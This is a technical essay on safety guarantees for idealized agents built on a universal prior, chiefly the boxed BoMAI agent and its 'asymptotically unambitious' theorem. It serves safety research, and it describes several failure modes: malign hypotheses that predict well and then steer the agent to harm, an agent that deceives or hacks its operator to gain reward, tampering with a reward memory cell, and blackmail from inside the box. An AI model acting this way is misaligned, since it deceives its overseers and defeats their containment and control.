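# Limit guarantees and early catastrophe in agents built on a universal prior

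## Universal prediction, malign hypotheses and three kinds of guarantee

A universal prior assigns a nonzero starting probability to every computable hypothesis, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964 as part of an idealized theory of prediction. Marcus Hutter later used it to define AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learning agent that receives a numerical reward after each action and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can. No real computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, but theorists study them because they are precise enough to prove theorems about, including some about safety.

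One kind of safety theorem proves that an agent will eventually stop relying on the models of the world that would lead it to seek power or manipulate people, but does not establish when. Before then, the agent may take an irreversible action. The value of such a proof therefore depends on what the agent could still do under it in the meantime, and on whether another design could offer protection from the first action.

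### Weighing every program

To predict the next bit in a sequence, Solomonoff's method considers every program that could output a sequence and gives a program $\ell$ bits long a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. This weighting is called a universal prior. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Universal prior*, uses the term more broadly, for any distribution that gives positive probability to "every thinkable hypothesis", on some reasonable reading of "every". Program length depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. Any general-purpose language can run an interpreter for any other, so any two of these priors differ by at most a constant factor, but as Xu points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), that factor can be large.

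For an agent, each hypothesis is a world-model $\nu$: feed in the history so far and the next action, and out come probabilities for the next observation and reward. In the notation that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the agent starts with a weight $w(\nu)$ for each model and, after a history $h$, revises it by Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{P_\nu(h)}{P_\xi(h)},\qquad P_\xi(h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h).$$

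The denominator $P_\xi$ is the Bayes mixture, the average of all the models' predictions weighted by each model's credibility. A model gains credibility when it gave the actual history a higher probability than this average did, and loses credibility when it gave a lower one.

An agent can act on the whole mixture, as AIXI does, or it can pick the single model with the highest current credibility and plan as if that model were true. Statisticians call this model the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and we call it the "top model" here.

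For example, suppose there are only two models, a rival with credibility 0.8 and the true model with 0.2. They make identical predictions for ten steps, so their credibilities don't change. At step eleven the rival gives a 1 probability 99%, and the true model gives it 1%. The mixture's probability for a 1 is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 79%, while an agent that uses only the top model takes the rival's 99%. The bit turns out to be 0. After this single observation, Bayes' rule cuts the rival's credibility to about 4% and raises the true model's to about 96%, but the agent has already acted.

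It also depends on the truth having had some weight to begin with. Bayes' rule only multiplies, so a model that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the true environment $\mu$ is among the agent's models and has positive weight $w(\mu)$. The mixture is then a sum that includes the true model's own term, which gives

$$P_\xi(h)\ \ge\ w(\mu)\,P_\mu(h)$$

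for every history. However badly the mixture predicts, the probability it gives to what actually happened can never fall behind the truth's by more than a factor of $1/w(\mu)$. Most error bounds in this field descend from that inequality, and so they contain the truth's prior weight, usually as its inverse or its logarithm.

If the agent's models include every computable one, the assumption requires only that the world be computable, with randomness allowed. But the agent then has to simulate whole worlds, and Cohen and colleagues call their own algorithm "wildly intractable". A Solomonoff predictor is also not computable, so it cannot learn any world that contains one. This conceptual problem is still open, according to a review in the comments under Xu's essay.

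Acting is harder than predicting because an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it took, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concludes that AIXI explores too little when it acts on a universal prior, so bias from the choice of language can persist forever. Under one contrived prior, every action has the same expected value for an AIXI with a finite lifetime.

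### Malign hypotheses

A universal prior includes every program, so it includes some that predict perfectly for a million steps and then err in the most damaging way possible. A model that predicts well for a time and then errs in a way that steers the agent to harm is called a malign hypothesis. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) uses the term for any hypothesis with catastrophic output, however it works inside. Demski argues that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be a poor basis for decisions, because a few errors do far more harm when an adversary places them than when they occur at random.

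The universal prior includes malign hypotheses by definition, but people disagree about how much weight they have. At first sight the weight should be small, because a program that specifies the correct predictions and also when and how to err is longer than one that only predicts correctly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that this is too quick, and Xu's essay develops the argument at length. A very short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws, and given enough time, some of those universes will produce living beings with goals. If the beings discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that someone in another world may be weighing programs like theirs, and that whatever appears at some easily specified spot in their universe may count as a prediction. They then have a reason to simulate that world and place accurate predictions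 at the spot, so that their program gains credibility. When a decision that matters to them comes along, they place something else there. This switch results from the beings' own planning, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule. Xu guesses that the rule, a fertile starting pattern and a way of reading out a cell together take about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By similar guesswork, the observations that identify one real and important decision would take a megabyte or more. A program that accounts for all of these observations has to be long anyway, and specifying the beings takes up very little of that length.

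The honest program, which simulates our universe, must also specify where in it to look: which planet, which sensor and starting when. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, traces the beings' advantage to this requirement. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that its data come from a robot's sensors rather than the middle of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify the full location. The beings' program can omit much of that information because they care only about influencing decision-makers, which already narrows down the location.

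The strength of this argument is disputed. Wyeth came to think it has no obvious logical flaw, but listed the conditions it requires. The other universe must be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early and have a great deal of spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about worlds they will never visit. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) objects that inhabitants of a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. At best they can simulate users of a practical approximation, which would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe to get its answer is slow. A reply in the comments argues that the beings don't need such a simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the officials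 will trust without simulating the government.

On the other side, Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the concern depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. Even Cohen, in the comments on his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), gave "maybe 1/5" as the chance that simulated beings dominate an earlier version of his agent's prior at some finite time, and conceded that this was very high for the purpose. All of these figures are guesses.

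### Benign models and unambitious agents

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types back observations and rewards. BoMAI chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only, and opening the door ends the episode. Anything its actions cause in the outside world therefore happens too late to affect that reward.

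That is a fact about the room, but BoMAI plans with a model of the room, so the definition applies to models. A world-model is benign if the current episode's rewards in the model do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode affect. In a model that is not benign, the reward might be whatever number is in a certain memory cell of the computer, even if somebody changes that number after the door opens. This model makes the same predictions as the benign one as long as nobody tampers with the cell, but an agent that plans with it has a reason to trick the operator into tampering. An agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious, because power outside the room would not increase the reward it counts.

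"Benign" and "unambitious" both describe the agent's motives towards the outside world, and neither guarantees anything about what happens inside the room. Cohen's original post called the agent "benign", and Wei Dai objected in the comments that such an agent would surely hack the operator's mind to give itself maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that there was no guarantee about what happens to the operator, and the title of the revised version used "unambitious" instead of "benign". In Wei Dai's other example, the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The agent will answer no even when the right answer is yes, because a yes makes the operator leave the room, which cuts the reward for the rest of the episode to zero.

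Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only to the extent that the operator can detect errors. They consider this a flaw that people can find and fix by trial and error. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it is given reward. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing.

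An agent with no motive to affect the outside world could still affect it. Wei Dai worried that an agent trying to win over its operator might come up with persuasive, damaging ideas that the operator would then spread outside the room. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely when nothing in the agent's objective selects for it. Neither had a proof, and unambitiousness, as the paper defines it, does not settle the question.

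### Three kinds of guarantee

A step is a deviation if the agent's prediction or action differs from the one the true model would have led to. The indicator $d_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is a deviation and 0 otherwise.

A limit guarantee is a proof that deviations stop after some finite time, which the proof leaves unspecified:

$$P\big(\exists t_0\ \forall t>t_0:\ d_t=0\big)=1.$$

The theorem about BoMAI has this form, except that "the top model is benign" replaces "$d_t=0$" and the probability approaches 1 as the designer tightens one setting of the prior. Cohen suspects that BoMAI is unambitious for its whole lifetime, but has proved only the limit guarantee.

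A total-error bound is a proof that the errors, summed over all time, stay below a fixed number $C$ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t\Big]\le C.$$

$C$ is usually larger when the true hypothesis has a smaller prior weight. Many published bounds sum a graded distance between predicted and true probabilities, but a plain count of errors makes the logic easier to follow. An agent that makes only finitely many errors eventually stops making them, so this bound implies the limit guarantee. The limit guarantee doesn't imply the bound, because it allows any number of errors before the agent stops.

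A lifetime guarantee needs a specified bad event. With $B_t$ for that event happening at decision $t$, it is a proof that

$$P\big(\exists t\ge 1:\ B_t\big)\le\delta$$

for some small $\delta$, with the count starting at the first step.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and, in every run, errs only at decision 3. Suppose also that this error kills the operator, which puts the world in an irreversible state (theorists call this a trap). The agent's accuracy is 99.9%. It satisfies the limit guarantee with $t_0=3$, though any run of 1,000 decisions is compatible with a limit guarantee, even a run with 1,000 errors, because the error-free stretch may begin at decision 1,001. The agent also satisfies every total-error bound with $C\ge 1$. But it violates every lifetime guarantee against killing the operator with $\delta<1$, because the operator dies in every run.

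If the error came at decision 900 instead, or were harmless, the agent would still satisfy the limit guarantee and the total-error bound, because neither formula has a term for how early an error comes or how bad it is.

A lifetime guarantee does not imply a limit guarantee. An agent that makes a harmless error at every tenth decision forever, and never a fatal one, satisfies a lifetime guarantee against fatal errors but violates the limit guarantee and every total-error bound. The probability that a fatal error ever happens cannot exceed the expected number of fatal errors, so a total-error bound with $C=0.01$ would also be a lifetime guarantee with $\delta=0.01$. With $C=20$, the same inequality puts no useful limit on the probability of a fatal error at decision 3, or at any other single decision.

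## What the "asymptotically unambitious" theorem proves

BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, maximizes only the current episode's reward. At the start of each episode it picks the model it gives the most weight and plans the whole episode as if that model were true. Its prior penalizes models for using memory. If a model needs $\ell$ cells of working memory during an episode, its weight includes a factor $\beta^\ell$, where the designer chooses $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The mentor takes over more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from such an episode.

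### Why the prior penalizes memory

The penalty addresses models like the earlier one, in which the reward is whatever number is in a certain memory cell. Unless somebody tampers with the cell, evidence can't distinguish this model from the benign one, so the prior has to favor the benign one.

Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine has two working tapes. One is unlimited, but the machine can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the machine must output all the observations and rewards using only the other tape, which has $\ell$ cells. A benign model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape. The memory-cell model must output the reward before the episode ends, so it has to work out on the short tape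 what the operator will do after leaving and whether anyone will tamper with the computer. This should take more cells.

That "should" is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. For small enough $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, every model that is non-benign and $\varepsilon$-accurate from some episode on uses more memory than the true model $\mu$. A model $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-accurate from episode $i$ on if

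$$\sup_A\big|P^\pi_\mu(A\mid h_{<i})-P^\pi_\nu(A\mid h_{<i})\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $h_{<i}$ is the history before episode $i$, $\pi$ is the policy that chooses the actions, and $A$ ranges over every event in the infinite future. So the model's probability for anything that might ever happen under this policy has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

The assumption covers only the few models that meet this strict standard, but it is still a strong assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a longer version of the paper, point out that a non-benign model may not correspond to anything recognizable in the world. Such models also have to use more memory than the true model.

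The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. For tasks with two or three state variables, the widest layer had 8 to 20 units, and for the two tasks with 24 variables it had 400 and 1,600. They present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable. They would like to see a test that compares an environment with a larger one that strictly contains it, but they found no data for that.

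In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, readers also raised a conceptual objection to an earlier assumption about computing time rather than memory. They argued that an operator thinks about the future when deciding what to type, so a model that predicts the operator well may have to simulate some of the outside world. Cohen replied that such a simulation would be useful but not perfectly useful, because the operator won't imagine everything a model needs to predict later episodes correctly. The same doubt applies to the memory assumption, which requires that a non-benign model always need at least one extra cell. If predicting the operator already requires a rough model of the outside world, a non-benign model needs fewer extra cells.

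### The order of the quantifiers

The main safety result is the Eventual Benignity theorem. Under the Space Requirements Assumption, and if the true model has positive prior weight,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P_\mu^{\pi^B}\big[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1,$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the top model at the start of episode $i$ and $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy.

Suppose the designer, who has to choose $\beta$ before the first episode, will accept a 1% risk of failure. Then there is a threshold such that, for any $\beta$ below it, at least 99% of possible runs have an episode $i_0$ after which every top model is benign. In the other runs, non-benign models may keep returning to the top forever.

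Because the theorem introduces $i_0$ last, $i_0$ can depend on $\beta$, the environment and all the chance events in the run. For any given environment and $\beta$, there is a number $N$ such that $i_0$ is below $N$ in nearly all of the runs that have an $i_0$. But the theorem gives no formula for $N$, and calculating it would require knowing the true environment. Nothing visible happens at $i_0$, so the operator can't wait for a signal. Like any limit guarantee, the theorem allows any number of failures before $i_0$.

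The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science assume this. The assumption matters more here than usual, because a non-benign model may give BoMAI a reason to cause such tampering. If BoMAI succeeds in doing so early on, the theorem no longer applies to that run.

### Two clocks

The proof sets $i_0$ to the later of two times. After the first, no model that uses more memory than $\mu$ (a "heavy" model) is ever the top model. After the second, the top model is always $\varepsilon$-accurate about the whole future, though which model is on top may change.

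Consider a time late enough that the top model is $\varepsilon$-accurate and heavy models no longer reach the top. If the top model were non-benign, the Space Requirements Assumption would imply that it is heavy, which is a contradiction. The top model must therefore be benign.

Lemma 1 covers the first clock. It shows that as $\beta$ goes to 0, the probability that heavy models eventually stop being the top model goes to 1. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues average all the heavy models into one model, $\rho$, which carries their total prior weight. They then use a result from Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*. It bounds at $1/c$ the chance that, infinitely often, the history is at least $c$ times as probable under $\rho$ as under the truth. With a small enough $\beta$, the truth starts with more than $c$ times the weight of $\rho$, so a heavy model can be on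 top only when the history is more than $c$ times as probable under $\rho$ as under the truth. The chance that this happens infinitely often is therefore below $1/c$.

The lemma gives a weak guarantee because it only rules out a heavy model ranking first infinitely often. It allows a run in which a heavy model ranks first in each of the first billion episodes and never again.

### Removing the first clock

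In fact the first clock isn't needed. The published proof doesn't take the extra step, but it requires only Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939 about quantities that are never negative and that, on average, don't grow from one step to the next, whatever has happened so far. (Mathematicians call them non-negative supermartingales.) Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, state it as follows. If $M_0, M_1, \ldots$ is such a quantity, then for every $C>0$

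$$P\big[\exists n\ge 0:\ M_n\ge C\big]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[M_0]}{C}.$$

For example, a gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and never gets favourable odds has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. This bound covers the whole game from the first bet, however long it lasts.

To apply this to BoMAI, let $w$ be the true model's prior weight and $W_{>}$ the total prior weight of all the heavy models. Before episode $i$, compare the heavy models with the truth:

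$$L_i=\sum_{\nu\text{ heavy}}w(\nu)\,\frac{P_\nu(h_{<i})}{P_\mu(h_{<i})},\qquad L_0=W_{>}.$$

When the next observation $x$ arrives, each ratio changes by a factor of $\nu(x)/\mu(x)$. The true model generates $x$, so the average factor is

$$\sum_x\mu(x)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\le\sum_x\nu(x)\le 1.$$

The probabilities of BoMAI's own actions are the same under both models, so they cancel. $L_i$ therefore does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality applies to it under any policy.

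A heavy model $\nu$ can be the top model only if its current credibility is at least the truth's, that is, if $w(\nu)P_\nu(h_{<i})\ge w\,P_\mu(h_{<i})$. In that case $L_i$ is at least $w$. Therefore

$$P_\mu\big[\text{a heavy model is ever the top model}\big]\le\frac{W_{>}}{w}.$$

This is a lifetime guarantee in which the bad event is a heavy model being on top. It holds from the first episode and covers infinitely many heavy models at once, even if each is most likely to be on top at a different time.

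Cohen and colleagues don't specify how the prior in the original paper depends on anything except memory. Suppose that it factorizes, so that the $k$-th Turing machine with $\ell$ cells has a weight proportional to $v(k)\beta^\ell$, and the $v(k)$ add up to 1. If the true model has $\ell^*$ cells and its machine has weight $v$, then

$$\frac{W_{>}}{w}=\frac{\sum_{\ell>\ell^*}\beta^\ell}{v\,\beta^{\ell^*}}=\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)\,v}.$$

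For a given risk, the required $\beta$ now depends on the true machine's probability before the memory penalty, $v$, and no longer on the number of cells in the true model. If $v=2^{-1000}$, roughly the weight of a program 1,000 bits long, a risk of 1% requires a $\beta$ of about $2^{-1007}$.

This penalty also applies to the true model. Each extra cell of memory divides a model's prior weight by $2^{1007}$, which takes about 1,007 bits of evidence to make up. A cruder rival with the same $v$ as the true model and ten fewer cells therefore starts 10,070 bits ahead. Each time the rival gives only 1% probability to an observation that the true model predicted with certainty, it loses about 6.6 bits, so it could make this mistake some 1,500 times before the true model overtook it. The designer makes $\beta$ small to stop models that use more memory from ranking first, but a smaller $\beta$ also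 lets inaccurate models that use less memory rank first for longer.

The simple formula fits the prior in the original paper but not the one in the 2021 version. In the later version, Cohen and colleagues also count the logarithm of the machine's number of internal states as memory, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell. Otherwise, a machine could store facts about the outside world in its internal states without a memory penalty. But with this change, a heavy model may use only a tiny fraction of a cell more memory than the truth, and then $\beta$ has to be far smaller to suppress it. The general bound $W_{>}/w$ still holds.

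### Why the second clock remains

With the first clock gone, a non-benign model can still be on top from the first episode if it isn't $\varepsilon$-accurate.

A model could agree with the truth until episode 5,000, then falsely predict that a certain message to the operator will bring maximum reward in that episode. If this is the top model when episode 5,000 begins, BoMAI sends the message. The model has made no errors before then, but $\varepsilon$-accuracy covers the whole future, so the model isn't $\varepsilon$-accurate in any episode before the message. The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't apply to it until after it has deviated. It can therefore be non-benign and use less memory than the truth, and the bound on heavy models doesn't apply to it.

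Ville's inequality doesn't help here. If we apply it to all the models that will deviate at some point, the bound on the probability is again their total prior weight divided by $w$. But the prior doesn't penalize these models for deviating later, and if their total weight is larger than $w$, the bound is greater than 1.

Hutter proved that, with probability 1 under the true distribution, the top model's predictions about the entire future eventually converge to the true ones, provided that the truth is one of countably many models. The proof needs no other assumption about the models. Hutter also gives an example showing that there is no general limit on how long this takes. Suppose there are only two models. The simpler one predicts ones forever, and the other, which is true, predicts $n$ ones and then zeros forever. The simpler model stays on top until the first zero, and $n$ can be arbitrarily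 large without changing the two prior weights. Hutter gives explicit bounds on the total error for predictions a fixed number of steps ahead, but for the infinite future there is no bound in terms of the prior alone.

If Cohen and colleagues had required accuracy only in the current episode, explicit error bounds would apply to the second clock. But the Space Requirements Assumption would then have to cover every non-benign model that predicts one episode well, including the model with the false prediction in episode 5,000. It's hard to see why such a model would need more memory than the true model in episode 1. The assumption as stated is plausible partly because it leaves these models out.

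Cohen discussed the two clocks in the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, when the design still used a penalty on computing time. One idea was to let the human mentor control the first $E$ episodes. If $E$ is large enough, the first clock runs out before BoMAI acts on its own. The second clock does not run out by then, because increasing $E$ also delays the time at which the top model becomes accurate. Cohen gave no reason for this delay, but an obvious one is that BoMAI gets no evidence about what its own plans would lead to while the mentor acts.

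Cohen found it somewhat comforting that, after the first clock has run out, BoMAI "has to be confused to be dangerous", much like a self-driving car. He could not think of a model that was both dangerous and likely to be ranked highest in that period, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory-cell problem. The comparison is too reassuring, because a self-driving car that is confused about the road usually makes other errors that its designers can notice. A malign hypothesis is confused only in that at least one of its predictions will be false, and until then it may predict as well as the true hypothesis.

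### Is trial and error enough?

In the same comments, Paul Christiano asked why the proof needed any of its special machinery, which at the time included an "amnesia antechamber" as well as the penalty on computing time. He argued that the top model loses credibility whenever it makes a different prediction from the intended one. This can happen only finitely many times, so $i_0$ can be some point after the last time.

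Cohen replied that this works only for predictions BoMAI tests. A model can correctly predict the results of BoMAI's actual actions and still be wrong about actions BoMAI never takes. For example, the memory-cell model never loses credibility to the benign one if nobody tampers with the cell.

Christiano answered that in this case it doesn't matter which of the two models BoMAI uses. To act on an incentive to corrupt the memory, BoMAI has to take an action for which the models make different predictions, and taking that action tests them. It can therefore act on the incentive only finitely many times.

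Cohen accepted the logic but said he had wanted a proof that doesn't rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. He thought the real achievement was showing that BoMAI's predictions about actions it hasn't taken become benign "without ever being tested". Christiano thought this aim was reasonable but went beyond what the theorem establishes. He doubted the design achieved it, because many things other than the memory cell could cause similar trouble, and the theorem deals with those only by taking a limit.

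The bound on heavy models partly supports both Cohen and colleagues and Christiano. If the memory-cell model needs as much memory as Cohen and colleagues expect, a small enough $\beta$ probably keeps it from ranking first in any episode, so BoMAI never has to try tampering to find out that it doesn't work, as it would if it learned this by trial and error. But Christiano was right that the theorem also relies on trial and error. A light model with one false prediction in episode 5,000 stays ranked first until BoMAI acts on the prediction and it fails.

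Christiano's version of the argument assumes that nothing irreversible happens at any finite time. Another comment in the thread applies this to Wei Dai's worry about simulated aliens. The theorem is consistent with the aliens causing trouble any finite number of times, as long as BoMAI can run enough episodes afterwards.

### How often the mentor takes over

The mentor lets BoMAI learn about actions it wouldn't choose itself. Cohen said that BoMAI doesn't explore on its own because the automatic methods he had considered would make it insatiably curious, and it would have to try killing everyone to make sure that this wasn't a way to get more reward.

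Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much information it expects to gain if the mentor takes over, both about the world and about the mentor's policy. The probability that the mentor takes over is this amount times a constant $\eta$, or 1 if the product is larger than 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities, $p_i$, satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^\infty p_i^2\Big]\le\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

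where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior (the total uncertainty that BoMAI starts with) and $w(\pi^h)$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy.

The numerator is there because BoMAI can't gain more information than it lacks at the start. The chance that the mentor takes over, $p_i$, is at most $\eta$ times the information BoMAI expects to gain if that happens. Multiplying both sides by $p_i$ shows that $p_i^2$ is at most $\eta$ times the information BoMAI expects to gain from the mentor in that episode. Averaged over everything BoMAI considers possible, the sum of $p_i^2$ over all episodes is therefore at most $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The true world and the true mentor make up a fraction $w(\pi^h)w(\mu)$ of that average, so the sum in the real world could be larger by a factor of $1/(w(\pi^h)w(\mu))$.

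The inverse makes the bound enormous. In the earlier example, $v=2^{-1000}$ and $\beta=2^{-1007}$. If the true model needs only 1,000 cells, which is surely too few to model a room with a person in it, then $w(\mu)$ is about $2^{-1{,}008{,}000}$ and the bound is more than $2^{1{,}008{,}000}$ times $\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. The mentor may take over far less often than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

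A finite sum of squares also doesn't mean that the mentor eventually stops taking control. If $p_i$ were $1/i$ in every episode $i$, the squares would add up to about 1.6, but the expected number of episodes the mentor controls would be infinite.

The mentor also does not protect against a malign hypothesis in the early episodes, because the mentor takes over when BoMAI expects to learn something, whether or not the situation is dangerous. With a small $\eta$, BoMAI may well control the first episode itself.

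### Before the limit

Cohen and colleagues write in their conclusion that they "can only offer informal claims" about what happens before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious. They mainly claim that a high probability of eventual unambitiousness can't be an accident, and that it suggests "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious" for its entire lifetime.

They also expect BoMAI to learn about the door before it learns much about the outside world. Opening the door early means no more reward for that episode, and BoMAI could easily learn this during episodes in which the mentor chooses its actions. Learning enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there should take much longer, because BoMAI never observes it directly. By then it would already believe that such plans earn nothing.

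This is plausible for a model that BoMAI builds up gradually from its experience. It is less convincing for a malign hypothesis, which is in the prior from the start and may already contain a detailed outside world. Such a hypothesis can correctly predict that opening the door ends the reward, gain credibility from every demonstration, and then predict something else in a later episode.

Wei Dai raised a similar objection in the comments. He wrote that if simulated aliens could control BoMAI before it becomes benign, it is misleading to say that everything is conspiring to make it benign. Cohen agreed that it would be misleading in that case, but he didn't think the aliens would be in control. Wei Dai had also asked for a concrete bound on how long BoMAI takes to become benign, and added that the answer might be "only of academic interest" if a single malign episode could lead to disaster.

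## How much error a bounded total allows

BoMAI's theorem allows any number of failures before the limit, whereas a bound on total error caps that number. The best-known bound of this kind is Solomonoff's, which came fourteen years after his prediction method, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. It caps the total squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, over infinite time, at a number that depends on how complex the true distribution is.

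A finite cap on the total error is surprising, since the predictor starts with every computable model as a candidate. But the cap can be large, and some harmful errors add little to the total.

### Solomonoff's budget

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derives a slightly stronger form of the bound in a few lines. At step $t$, after the history $h_{<t}$, compare the true probabilities for the next observation with the Bayes mixture's:

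$$d_t=\sum_x P_\mu(x\mid h_{<t})\,\ln\frac{P_\mu(x\mid h_{<t})}{P_\xi(x\mid h_{<t})}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when the mixture matches the true probabilities, and it grows when the mixture gives too little probability to things that happen. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats when the mixture gives 60% and 1.6 nats when it gives 99%.

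Now add up the divergences over the first $n$ steps and average over the histories that the true model generates. The probability of a whole history is the product of its step-by-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[d_t]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{P_\mu(h_{1:n})}{P_\xi(h_{1:n})}\Big]\le\ln\frac1w.$$

The last step uses the inequality from the beginning, that a history's true probability is at most $1/w$ times the probability the mixture gives it. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $n$, so the bound holds for infinite time.

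If the truth's prior weight is $2^{-1000}$, the expected sum of the divergences $d_t$ over all steps is at most 693 nats. Let $v_t$ be the error at step $t$, the largest gap between the true probability and the mixture's for any event at that step. Pinsker's inequality gives $d_t\ge 2v_t^2$, so a step with an error of at least 0.1 adds at least 0.02 nats to the sum, and the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700. A step with an error of at least 0.5 adds at least half a nat, so the expected number of those is at most about 1,390.

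The first of these counts is close to what can happen. Suppose that the truth is a fair coin, and that a rival model with nearly all the prior weight gives heads a 60% chance. Each flip shifts the log odds toward the true model by an average of 0.0204 nats, so the true model needs about 34,000 flips to overcome its lower prior weight. Until then, the mixture's probability of heads is off by 0.1 at almost every flip.

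In this example the errors come at the start, but only because the rival disagrees with the truth from the start. The same budget also allows errors that start later or are more spread out. If the rival gave 50% for the first ten million flips and 60% after that, the 34,000 errors would begin at flip 10,000,001. If it gave 60% on only one flip a day, they would go on for about 93 years.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that for this reason the bound doesn't imply any rate of convergence. A finite sum would imply a rate if the errors had to shrink steadily, but they don't. The paper also shows that, in a single run, the chance that the count is more than $1/\delta$ times the limit on its average is below $\delta$. So an operator who wants to be 99% sure has to allow for 3.47 million steps with an error of at least 0.1, unless a sharper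 argument applies to the case at hand.

### Small errors can add up without limit

Only the squared errors have a bounded sum. For the errors themselves, Hutter's argument gives a limit that grows with time:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[v_t]\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(1/w)}{2}}.$$

With $w=2^{-1000}$ and a million steps, the bound on total error is about 18,600. In the coin example, a predictor can come close to this bound. If the rival gives heads a probability of 51.86% instead of 60%, the truth gains so little weight per flip that it takes about a million flips to catch up. The mixture's prediction is off by 0.0186 for nearly all of those flips.

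An error of less than two percentage points is harmless in most decisions, but not in a long series of close ones. Suppose an agent can pay 51p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Under the mixture, the ticket's expected value is nearly 52p, so the agent buys it every time and loses a penny per flip on average, or £10,000 over a million flips.

With a fixed set of models, this square-root growth can't continue forever, because the sum of the squared errors would then be infinite. The sum of the errors themselves can still be infinite. If a rival model gives heads a probability of $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{t+2}$ at flip $t$, it approaches the truth so quickly that the evidence never eliminates it. The mixture's errors then shrink like $1/t$, and their sum grows without bound, though very slowly.

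If the world is deterministic, the error at each step is $1-p$, where $p$ is the mixture's probability for what actually comes next. Since $1-p\le-\ln p$, the plain errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states this bound for Solomonoff's predictor, alongside a bound on squared errors for worlds that involve chance.

### The mixture and the top model

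So far the predictor has used the whole mixture, but BoMAI plans with only the top model, which can make the number of errors exponentially larger.

In the 2009 paper on the top model, Hutter explains the difference using deterministic models, each of which predicts one exact sequence. Suppose a predictor discards each model at its first mistake and follows the majority vote of the rest, weighted by their prior weights. Whenever the majority is wrong, the predictor discards at least half of the remaining weight. It never discards the true model, so the remaining weight can't fall below that model's prior weight $w$, and the predictor makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes.

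A predictor that follows only the top model may have to eliminate every model that ranks above the truth, one mistake at a time. Each of these models has a weight of at least $w$, so there can be nearly $1/w$ of them.

| Way of predicting | What the bound limits | Limit | $w=2^{-10}$ | $w=2^{-1000}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, deterministic world | sum of errors | $\ln(1/w)$ | 6.9 | 693 |
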